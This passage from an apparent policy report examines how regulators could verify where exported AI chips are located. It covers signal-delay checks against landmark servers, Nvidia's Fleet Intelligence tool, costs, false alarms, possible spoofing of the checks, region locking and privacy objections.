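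The mismatch is therefore a reason to ask Megaspeed for a full list of its sites and then check them. Changes in capacity can raise questions too. In a February 2026 letter, Bridge told its lenders that another company, Zenlayer, had taken over all of Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts, but it did not say what happened to the many servers that Nvidia had seen there the previous fall. If those servers had filled the larger site, they would not all have fit into 18 megawatts. Megaspeed also has a 300-megawatt campus in the Malaysian state of Johor, but the *MSFusion Johor Campus* page in the industry directory Baxtel lists it as planned or under construction.

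### Power meters and satellite images

Meter readings from the landlord or the electricity company show how much power a tenant actually uses, while a lease shows only how much it may use. The readings could reveal that a building supposedly full of AI servers is using almost no power. They are easy to collect if the landlord cooperates, and an inspector could ask for them every month.

Low power use can have an innocent cause. Cui and colleagues found that the H100 GPUs in their study averaged 20% utilization during early deployment, and that some had no scheduled work. High power use is also weak evidence that the chips are still there, because an operator could run older chips or other equipment to use up electricity. A sudden drop at a site that had been busy for months is more informative, especially if the operator reports no loss of customers.

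When nobody will provide a lease or a meter reading, analysts can use satellite images to follow a data center's construction and estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* combines satellite and drone images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one DayOne campus in Johor can supply 473 megawatts to computing equipment. The estimate partly relies on the assumption that four buildings, which looked mostly complete in April 2026, would take three months to finish and another three to reach full capacity.

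The owner of the campus's chips is unknown, and Epoch AI does not link the campus to Speedmatrix. A tenant with 18 megawatts there would account for less than 4% of the campus's total power. If that tenant removed all its servers, the rooftop cooling equipment would look the same.

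## How signal delay shows where a chip is

Delay-based location verification measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and come back, then uses that time to work out how far away the chip can be. The chip must be running and connected to a network. Nobody has to travel to the data center, so an automated check could run every day.

Landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, take the measurements. The chip identifies itself by attestation, the same cryptographic proof that an inspector can ask for on site.

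### One challenge and one reply

Suppose an operator says that its chips are in Singapore, and there is a landmark server in the city. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark server generates a new random number, called the challenge, starts a clock and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives. The elapsed time is the round-trip time.
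4. The server verifies the signature, which shows which chip replied, and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The chip has to sign its reply because any computer can answer an ordinary ping, the empty message that engineers use to test a connection. As in an on-site attestation, the number it signs has to be new each time. Otherwise a computer next to the landmark could send back a stored signature almost instantly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes the same exchange for regulators to locate chips, and lists converting time to distance as one of the method's technical difficulties.

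The basic conversion is simple:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the signal's maximum speed, and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal covers that distance twice.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses both speeds. If a signal travels through fiber and the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km away, because the signal has to go there and back. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

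Using the speed of light in a vacuum gives a more cautious limit, because no signal can travel faster. Radio waves move through air at almost this speed, so a microwave or satellite link can sometimes carry a signal faster than fiber. At the vacuum speed, the same 6 ms reply means the chip could be up to 900 km away.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
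|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

### Singapore and Hainan

The island province of Hainan is the closest part of China to Singapore, apart from small outposts in the South China Sea. Its southern coast is just under 2,000 km away in a straight line. A signal in fiber would take at least about 20 ms to make the round trip, and even at the speed of light in a vacuum it would take about 13 ms.

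| Fastest reply to a landmark in Singapore | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|
| Under 13 ms | No |
| 13 to 20 ms | Only if the signal travels faster than it would in fiber |
| Over 20 ms | Yes |

A 6 ms reply is much too fast to have come from Hainan, or from the rest of mainland China, which is farther away. But it doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because the reply could have come from Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is a little over 300 km away, and Johor Bahru is only about 25 km from central Singapore. A signal in fiber could travel to Johor Bahru and back in a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary variation in network delays can easily hide that difference.

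This limits what the method could have shown in Singapore's fraud cases, where the servers went on to Malaysia. If the chips had been answering challenges, a landmark in Singapore could have shown that they were not in China. It probably could not have shown whether they were in Singapore or Malaysia, which could matter because a transfer between the two countries may need its own license.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two problems. Locating a chip without any prior information requires a precise and well-distributed network of landmarks. Showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier, especially when the chip is far from that country. IAPS considers the method ready to try for this narrower purpose but sees several unresolved difficulties with the general one.

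### What a slow reply can mean

A signal needs a minimum time to cover a given distance, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply leaves many locations possible, because a reply can take longer than the distance requires. If the fastest reply to the Singapore landmark takes 40 ms, the chip could be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, or down the street from the landmark on a slow connection.

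An operator can easily delay replies, but this won't make a distant chip look close. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be. If that area covers half the world, a regulator has a reason to ask questions.

Repeating the measurement filters out many delays unrelated to distance. A more technical design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings in a row and keep only the shortest time. If four replies take 31, 9, 6 and 14 ms, the 6 ms reply sets the limit of 600 km. The slower replies are consistent with that limit, because congestion may have delayed them. The document also recommends comparing results over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

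A regulator could use this asymmetry by making the operator responsible for a fast reply. For a chip in Singapore, the rule might require at least one reply under 13 ms every day. An honest operator with a poor connection could then improve it or ask for a landmark closer to its building, and the regulator would not have to investigate each slow reply.

A chip's past reply times can also help show whether it has moved. If a chip has answered a landmark in about 5 ms for months, and its fastest reply is suddenly 45 ms, somebody may have moved it. IAPS suggests watching for such changes, but notes that a new network connection can also cause them. The operator should have a record of any new connection.

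### Where the extra milliseconds come from

The round-trip time includes more than the shortest possible journey:

t = 2L / v + p + q

L is the length of the route between the landmark and the chip, p is the time the equipment at the chip's end takes to process the challenge, and q is the time the messages spend waiting in the network. The basic formula treats the whole delay as straight-line travel time, so the limit it gives is never smaller than the real distance but is often much larger.

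According to the design document, internet providers in some regions send domestic traffic through other countries. Suppose that a landmark and a chip are both in Jakarta, but their messages go through Singapore, about 900 km away. Each message travels 1,800 km, so the round trip takes at least 18 ms in fiber, and the delay shows only that the chip is within 1,800 km of the landmark. That would still rule out Hainan, which is about 2,700 km from Jakarta.

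Processing adds a delay even when the chip is next to the landmark. If a chip is known to need at least 4 ms to sign a challenge, the landmark can subtract that time, so a 10 ms reply means the chip is at most 600 km away instead of 1,000. The subtraction is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. Variation in signing time is harder to correct for. If signing takes anywhere from 4 to 9 ms, the landmark can still subtract only 4, and the other 5 ms could be either signing time or up to 500 km of distance.

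One way around slow signatures is to identify the chip before timing the signal. In the design document, the chip and the landmark first set up an encrypted connection and authenticate each other. The landmark then times short pings over this connection. But most accelerators can't run the exchange, so an ordinary processor in the server does it for them. The pings might then measure the distance to that processor instead of the accelerator. According to the document, the processor should therefore pass on only messages that the accelerator has signed, and must not be able to copy the accelerator's key or use it from far away.

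In *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through nearby cell towers, honest round trips on a standard 5G network took between 27 and 57 ms, mainly because each device must wait for the network to schedule its transmissions. A limit that accepts all honest replies would have to allow 30 ms of variation, equivalent to 3,000 km of fiber, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. The proposal instead uses a special low-delay 5G service, which reduced the variation in simulation to 2.6 ms, or about 260 km.

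Data centers normally have wired connections, which don't wait for a radio network's schedule.

### How several landmarks narrow the area

One landmark gives a circle on the map, with the chip somewhere inside it. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

Malacca is on Malaysia's west coast, between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore. If a chip in a data center there answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 2 ms and one in Singapore in 2.5 ms, it is within 200 km of the first city and 250 km of the second. Circles with these radii overlap in a lens-shaped area about 140 km wide and 320 km long. This area is much smaller than either circle, but it includes part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, across the strait. A landmark on Malaysia's east coast might exclude Sumatra if it got a fast enough reply.

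An extra landmark helps only if it narrows down where the chip could be. If a landmark in London gets a reply in 170 ms, the chip must be within 17,000 km, which excludes very little. The design document therefore calls for landmarks close to where the chips are supposed to be, with especially many near the borders of restricted countries. Taiwan is a difficult case because the strait between it and mainland China is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a signal in fiber could cross it and return in 1.3 ms.

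Landmarks can also measure how slow the local network normally is by pinging one another and comparing the delays with the known distances between them. Suppose 95% of the landmark pairs with a 10 ms round trip are less than 700 km apart. If a chip replies in 10 ms, a landmark could then set the chip's maximum distance at 700 km, instead of the 1,000 km that the speed of light in fiber allows. The design document proposes a calibration curve of this kind, based on work by Sheng and colleagues (2024), with regular updates as networks change.

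The tighter limit is sometimes wrong, since about 5% of the landmark pairs are farther apart than the curve allows. If an honest chip had the same 5% chance of exceeding each landmark's limit, and the errors were independent, at least one of five landmarks would be wrong about 23% of the time. The chip's true location would then look impossible. Sheng and colleagues' method can tolerate some faulty landmarks, including ones that an attacker controls. A regulator might use the calibrated limits to decide which chips to look at more closely, and the physical limits when it needs firmer evidence.

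### How precise the result is

Published estimates of precision vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the US bill that would require location checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

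At 100 km per millisecond, a precision of 32 km is about a third of a millisecond. A landmark that uses only the physical limit can achieve this only if it is within 32 km of the chip and the route, processing and network together add almost no delay. A data center near a well-connected landmark might come close, but this seems unlikely at most sites without calibration or several nearby landmarks.

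The design document cites two measured results. Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a precision of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Part of this evidence is a median error of less than 100 km, so half of those errors were larger than the median. Both regions have dense, direct networks, and results in Southeast Asia could be worse. The document calls for measurements in the countries where the chips are supposed to stay.

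An error of several hundred kilometers would often be acceptable for chips in Singapore or Malaysia, because China is so far away. With the same error, the method could not distinguish Taiwan from the mainland or confirm that the chips are in the building the operator declared. Signal delays to a landmark in Singapore would be similar for two data centers in Johor, so an inspector would still have to find out which one holds the chips.

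### Why not use GPS or an IP address?

GPS is far more precise, with an error of about 3 meters in good conditions. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and the satellite signals it uses. AI Frontiers notes that data center walls often block these signals, and according to IAPS, faking them costs about $200.

An antenna on the roof would improve reception, but it could stay in Malaysia after the chips had left. The design document suggests an extra check near borders using Europe's Galileo satellites, whose signals carry a cryptographic signature that makes them harder to fake. The signature would show that the signal came from a satellite, but the chip could still be far from the antenna.

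An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, is even easier to check, because databases link addresses to places. But the address may belong to a machine that only forwards the traffic. A chip in Shanghai could send its messages through a rented server in Kuala Lumpur and appear to have a Malaysian address. In a delay check, that detour would make the reply slower. An IP address is still a useful cross-check, since an honest operator's address and delays should point to the same country.

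Phones can also estimate their position from nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers. IAPS puts the precision of this method at about 50 to 500 meters in most cities, but chips would typically need an added antenna, and the method relies on insecure infrastructure. Delay measurements are much less precise than any of these methods are in good conditions. Their advantage is that the landmark takes the measurement, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a location reported by the operator's equipment.

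### The H100 prototype

Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary but successful. According to Transformer, the prototype's landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software in Google's data centers. The chip proved its identity using a built-in feature, and the landmarks timed its replies.

Neither account gives the measured delays, the number of trials or the error in kilometers. The prototype is evidence that H100s already in use can take part in such a check without new hardware. Without those figures, though, it provides little evidence about how often the check would place a chip outside its permitted country when the chip is actually inside it. A regulator would most need to know that error rate before acting on the results.

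Renting landmarks saves money and time, since nobody has to buy machines or find buildings for them. But the design document advises against data centers that route traffic through a private network, because this can add delay, and recommends those with direct connections to the chip owner's internet provider. Google, which provides Cloud Run, has a large private network. Cloud Run customers also choose a region rather than a particular building, so they may not know the landmark's exact position. These problems are minor when checking whether a chip is in Singapore or Hainan, but serious when trying to locate it to within 30 km.

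### What landmarks and firmware would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the basic software on the chip, would cost under $1 million. A network of landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, this range is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months.

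The 2024 IAPS report gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run a simple software system for several years. At $25,000 per landmark a year, $1 million would pay for only ten landmarks over four years, with nothing left for firmware. The estimate therefore seems to be based on cheaper servers or a network that covers only a few high-risk places. Such a network could be enough to start with, because most of the reported diversion routes run through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network aimed at smuggling could probably be smaller.

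Inspections would not necessarily cost more in total than landmarks. Grunewald estimates that auditing a million chips would cost about $2.5 million a year, the same as the smallest landmark network in Avellar and Grunewald's range. But each additional data center needs more visits, while one landmark can serve many. Even at $12.5 million a year, landmarks for a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year.

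In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers would run the landmarks, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or chip owners to start a check. Chip makers have the technical knowledge, but a company like Nvidia would be checking its own customers. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some landmarks itself or receiving the signed results directly. Chip owners would also need to let outside pings through their data center firewalls, which normally block them.

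### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia presents its Fleet Intelligence tool as a way to verify location, but the tool started as monitoring software. Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025) announced an optional service that customers would install themselves to track their GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and faults. The announcement did not mention smuggling or signal delay. It stated that Nvidia's GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

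News coverage at the time put more emphasis on location. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a December 2025 story, cites an Nvidia official who said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as accurately as other internet services can. These accounts are compatible because software can estimate a location from delays without tracking hardware in the chip.

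Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026. Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes how it works. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on the processors, memory, network and GPUs, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read the server's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

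The service also does attestation, in which the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and configuration, and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values. The check runs daily or at the customer's request, and the customer sees whether each GPU passed. A pass is strong evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but it doesn't show where the GPU is, because a genuine GPU in Shanghai could pass too.

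Nvidia supports attestation in this service only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor the H100, which is from the older Hopper generation, but can't attest it. The prototype used H100s, so the restriction seems to come from the service, not the chip. This matters because H100s were the chips removed in the best-documented Malaysian case, and many H100s are still in use.

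The location shown to the customer is a label. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says customers can group their servers into "compute zones", such as a data center, a state or a country. A new server appears as "Unassigned" until someone puts it in a zone. According to *Usage*, Nvidia's documentation for the agent, the zone is optional, and the operator can set, overwrite or delete it. An operator could therefore label a server "Malaysia" even if it was in another country.

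Neither document describes a delay measurement or an estimated location, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. Nvidia may do this on its own servers without showing it to customers, or in a version that the documentation doesn't cover. The difference matters to an auditor because a measured delay limits where the chip can be, while a zone label is only what the operator typed.

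### Who sees the data

Customers log in to an Nvidia account to see their own GPUs on a dashboard. Nvidia hosts the service, so it also receives the data, and it says it gathers anonymous information about faults across all installations. BIS does not appear in the user guide, which is written for the people who run the servers.

Customers can download their inventory as a spreadsheet, but an auditor should not rely on that copy, because the operator could edit it before handing it over. Records sent directly from Nvidia would be better evidence, especially if they included the signed attestations and the time of each check.

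The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and customers can change this period. Companies have to keep export transaction records for five years, so an investigator looking into a two-year-old shipment might find the invoice but no location data. The operator can also stop the agent or disconnect it from the service with a single command. Operators may have legitimate reasons to do so, such as retiring a machine, but the record continues only if the operator cooperates.

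### The requirement of November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out computing power on AI chips. Nvidia said thetool was meant "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

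Until then, the service had been largely voluntary, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Operators are now supposed to use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the announcement also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

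Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, did not list the chips it covers and did not say what happens to a provider that refuses. The announcement also did not say whether BIS would receive any data outside an audit. If BIS has to request an audit to see any data, chips could be gone for months before an official looks at the record, even if the service checks them every day.

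Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use the tool if this helped its customers get approved for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules could slow business with honest customers. A free program that runs in the background would probably burden those customers less than repeated inspections.

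Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. A company like Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, would fall under the new requirement, and Nvidia could compare the number of GPUs that report to the service with the number Nvidia's partners had delivered. But a shell company like the one that bought the 2,400 H100s in Malaysia might not have to install the tool if it didn't present itself as a cloud provider.

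## What location checks miss, and the objections to them

A chip can't respond to a landmark server without power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a delay check therefore misses any diversion between export and installation, while the chips are on a truck or in a warehouse. The chips in Megaspeed's closed boxes couldn't have responded either, and a smuggler doesn't need to fake a location for chips that never report one.

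### What silence can mean

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be on its way to China, but it may also be broken, stored as a spare, switched off for maintenance or blocked by a new firewall. IAPS suggests that regulators look more closely at chips that have never reported or have stopped reporting, but landmarks can't be used to distinguish between these causes.

A rule for silence could work in three steps. The periods are illustrative:

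1. A chip in use must answer at least once every seven days, and a new chip must answer for the first time within 60 days of delivery.
2. If a chip misses its deadline, the operator has a week to declare where it is and why it is silent, with evidence such as a repair record or a warehouse address.
3. If the operator gives no reason, or an implausible one, the regulator asks for a video walkthrough or sends an inspector.

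Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar order, with delay checks running all the time and anomalies leading to video or on-site inspections.

A shorter deadline would flag more honest operators, because ordinary maintenance can take a server out of service for up to 48 hours. A seven-day deadline avoids most of these false alarms but leaves more than enough time to fly a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, and even one day would be enough. The rule can only limit how long a loss goes unnoticed. If an inspector needs two weeks to arrange a visit, the regulator would discover the loss about four weeks after the chip's last answer. With two random visits a year and no location checks, a loss would go unnoticed for six months on average.

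### False alarms

Repairs alone would cause many alarms. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45%, about 4,500 of every million chips would go permanently silent each year. If BIS made a separate visit for each, it would need about three times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2023. When a repair is documented, inspectors should therefore normally wait until the next routine visit, when they can ask to see the broken chip.

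All 8,000 chips at a site could stop responding at once because of a network failure or because someone stole them. The regulator should treat this as one event. Once the operator says the connection is working again, the chips should respond with roughly the same delays as before. If they don't, someone should visit the site quickly.

New equipment is harder to judge. Suppose an honest operator receives 1,000 servers at once and can install 50 a week. After 60 days, about 430 are running and about 570 are overdue. The operator could avoid the alarm by submitting an installation schedule in advance, but a smuggler would also benefit from a long schedule. The regulator could ask for the address where the uninstalled servers are stored and have an inspector open a few of the boxes.

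Chips that answer can also cause false alarms if the rule requires a fast reply. IAPS tested the most cautious limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, against real network delays. It estimated that this limit might fail to clear chips that were in their declared locations in more than half of cases, even when they were fairly close to a landmark. In its data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, a 356 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, a range that covers the whole Earth.

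These are average times, so the fastest replies might rule out more. But if every message takes the same long detour, the regulator needs another kind of check.

### Faked answers

For diverted chips to look compliant, an operator needs something to answer the location checks in their place with a believable delay. The main ways to evade the checks target the network, the landmarks or the chip's secret key.

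| Target | What the attacker gains | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Network path | Altered reply times, which enlarge the possible area or shift the estimated location | Hard time limits and landmarks close to the declared site |
| Landmark servers | False measurements | Several independent, well-protected landmarks, and calculations that tolerate a few faulty ones |
| Secret key | Another device can answer in the chip's name | A key stored inside the chip, and occasional inspections |

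The regulator has to balance clearing honest chips against guarding against network manipulation. Calibrated limits, which reflect how slow the local network normally is, clear more honest chips than the speed-of-light limit. But they assume that nobody has a much faster connection than usual, and IAPS notes that most published research makes the same assumption, often implicitly. A well-equipped attacker might fool the calibrated limit, so the regulator should check suspicious sites against the speed-of-light limit.

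Placing landmarks close to the chips makes the measurements more precise, but IAPS warns that a hostile country's agents can more easily take over landmarks in or near that country. For Southeast Asia, a regulator could put landmarks in several buildings with different owners and compare the results.

The secret key seems better protected. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. Someone with highly specialized tools might still remove it. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker would probably have to repeat the work for every chip, unless a software flaw exposed many keys at once.

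A registry that ties each chip to a declared site makes all of these attacks harder. An attacker then has to make a chip in China appear to be at its own registered site, rather than just somewhere permitted, and that site may be thousands of kilometers away.

IAPS doesn't expect location checks to stop every government or intelligence agency. It thinks the checks would probably deter companies that are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught, and would raise costs for attackers who don't mind being discovered. It compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

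Unanswered location checks are probably a more immediate problem than faked delays. None of the reported diversions involved a faked delay, but this is weak evidence about what smugglers would do in future, because nobody is known to have been running delay checks on those chips. Still, once a shell company has sold its chips and disappeared, the new user has little reason to answer the checks. The missed deadline would reveal that the chips were gone, perhaps months before the next inspection, but there might be nobody left to explain it.

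### The right place but the wrong user

Suppose 8,000 chips in Johor reply to a landmark in Singapore in 1 ms every day. They are certainly not in China, but a developer in Beijing could be renting all of them, and the replies wouldn't show who is sending them work.

This is a practical concern, because Megaspeed's business was renting out computing power, and Alibaba was one of its customers. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their model development. Much of this rental was lawful before BIS issued its remote access rule.

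Renting 8,000 chips can give a developer as much computing power as smuggling them, for as long as the lease lasts. The main difference is that the chips' owner can end the lease if the United States objects, whereas the United States usually can't cut off access to smuggled chips. Effective location checks could therefore be worthwhile even if they only pushed developers from smuggling to renting, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the total computing power that Chinese developers use.

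Finding the real user requires different records. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which an auditor examines how much capacity a cloud provider has supplied to its customers. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. Cloud providers could also check whether a customer's stated use fits its known line of business. A small trading company that rents thousands of accelerators would need to explain why. But a renter can use a shell company just as a buyer can, so the provider may also need to find out who owns its customer.

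### Is the technology ready?

The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the US bill that would require location checks, saying the association's members, which include Nvidia, could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, who has an interest in the bill looking practical, said they never put this in writing,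 and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

There is also evidence besides his account. AI Frontiers reports that by May 2025, Nvidia had publicly acknowledged that a system sending limited data, including a chip's location, was technically feasible. Researchers later built the H100 prototype. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling.

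The better objection to location checks is that they are untested, since it is now hard to argue that chip makers can't build any kind of check. Nvidia hasn't published how often its tool gets a chip's country wrong. Success in a cooperative data center is also weak evidence that a check would work where the owner is trying to deceive it.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page that supports the bill, accuses trade associations of setting an impossible condition by asking for the technology to be validated at global scale before anyone has to deploy it. The criticism is fair if the associations also oppose trials. Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud providers could serve as a trial. The company could publish how many chips stopped reporting, how many failed a check, and how many of those that failed were actually where they were supposed to be. It could also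 invite outside researchers to try to deceive the system.

The trade associations also point out that many data centers are "air-gapped", meaning they have little or no connection to the internet. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill allows alternatives such as on-site audits and certifications from US-headquartered companies that keep control of the chips. These are reasonable options for a secure laboratory. But a dishonest operator could declare its site air-gapped to avoid daily checks, so the regulator should verify that claim and inspect these sites more often.

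Money may influence both sides. Chip makers profit from sales whether or not the buyer is honest, and companies that sell location software or landmark services would gain customers if location checks were required. The vendors' claims about their products need as much testing as the chip industry's claims that those products won't work.

### Backdoors and remote shutdown

A delay check measures how long a chip takes to respond. A stronger design could disable the chip if it responded incorrectly or not at all. People often raise fears of remote shutdown against both, but those fears apply only to the stronger design.

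China's government raised such concerns in the summer of 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to a meeting about US proposals to add tracking and positioning functions to exported chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A week later, Nvidia published a blog post in English and Chinese repeating that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely). It urged US policymakers to drop such ideas, which it called a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors.

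Nvidia's answer didn't rule out location checks, and four months later it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's position that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and argues that a delay check would be such a feature. The software could not change how the chip runs, and the chip would keep working even if it were moved to another country. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese technology news story, made a similar distinction, cautioning readers not to think of Fleet Intelligence as a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system.

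This addresses most of the fear about the delay method. Any software that receives messages from outside can still contain flaws, so independent researchers should be able to examine it. And if the owner controls the software, which reassures honest customers, a dishonest owner can easily switch it off to stop responding. The regulator then has to rely on deadlines and visits because it can't force the chip to respond.

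IAPS calls the stronger design "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Printer makers already use a form of it to stop cartridges from working outside their intended region. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until its owner explained the problem. Foster wants to go further than the current bill. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce legislation requiring advanced GPUs to have an operating license, which would be verified before a chip could connect.

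Region locking would partly solve the problem of chips that don't answer, because a chip that never answered would stop working. But it would make mistakes much more harmful. If a daily check wrongly failed 0.1% of a million honest chips, a system that only reported failures would flag 1,000 chips a day, and repeating the test could clear many of them. A lock that acted immediately would switch off all 1,000, and losing one chip can interrupt a job that runs on thousands. An attacker who took over the locking system might be able to disable far more.

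AI Frontiers notes that a secure version may also require more extensive changes to the chips, which the current bill doesn't require. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the draft bill doesn't mandate kill switches and leaves measures such as slowing chips down for later study. An objection to region locking is therefore a reason to oppose Foster's next proposal, or to worry that a mild requirement will lead to a stricter one, but not a reason to reject delay measurements.

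### The Clipper Chip comparison

Critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip gave law enforcement a built-in way to read encrypted communications. Security experts argued that criminals or foreign spies could exploit the same access, and the government abandoned the program after a backlash.

The CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why the comparison to the Clipper Chip fails. A delay check needs a software update rather than special hardware, it can't read what the chip is processing, and companies would run it openly, whereas the Clipper Chip used secret algorithms. The second reason is the most important because the Clipper Chip was dangerous for the access it gave to private messages. Someone who stole a landmark server would get only reply times and chip identities.

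The comparison does fit in one respect. In both cases a government asks for a feature that serves its own purposes in a product that other people buy, and foreign customers may distrust the product even if the feature is harmless.

Supporters sometimes point out that an iPhone can also report its location, and that its owner can disable it remotely if someone steals it. The comparison shows that people accept location features, but a phone's owner benefits from them and decides when to use them. The comparison is also a poor way to reassure critics about shutdown, because remote disabling is what they fear.

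### Privacy

A delay check would reveal little about an individual chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would not disclose how the customer is using the chip, and "not even where exactly the chip is". The CAIS Action Fund says that operators already collect more sensitive data, such as power use, which could reveal when a company is training a model. It also says that chip companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

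A complete registry would reveal more than a single check. A competitor or foreign intelligence agency that stole it could learn how many chips each company owned and roughly where they were. The registry should be as secure as other confidential business records, and each auditor should see only the entries for the sites under review.

Leaving the data with chip companies protects their customers from government surveillance, but BIS then depends on sellers to report their own buyers. The Megaspeed case shows the risk, since Nvidia publicly gave assurances about chips its staff had not fully checked. As a compromise, BIS could receive a signed list of failed checks and chips that fail to respond, without any data on chips that pass. Chip companies would then have less discretion over which problems to report.

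Privacy also explains why location checks can't solve the remote access problem. They collect no information about the customer's work, so they can't identify the customer. Any audit that identifies the customer has to collect more sensitive information and will face stronger privacy objections than the delay method does.

### Lost sales and the burden on honest operators

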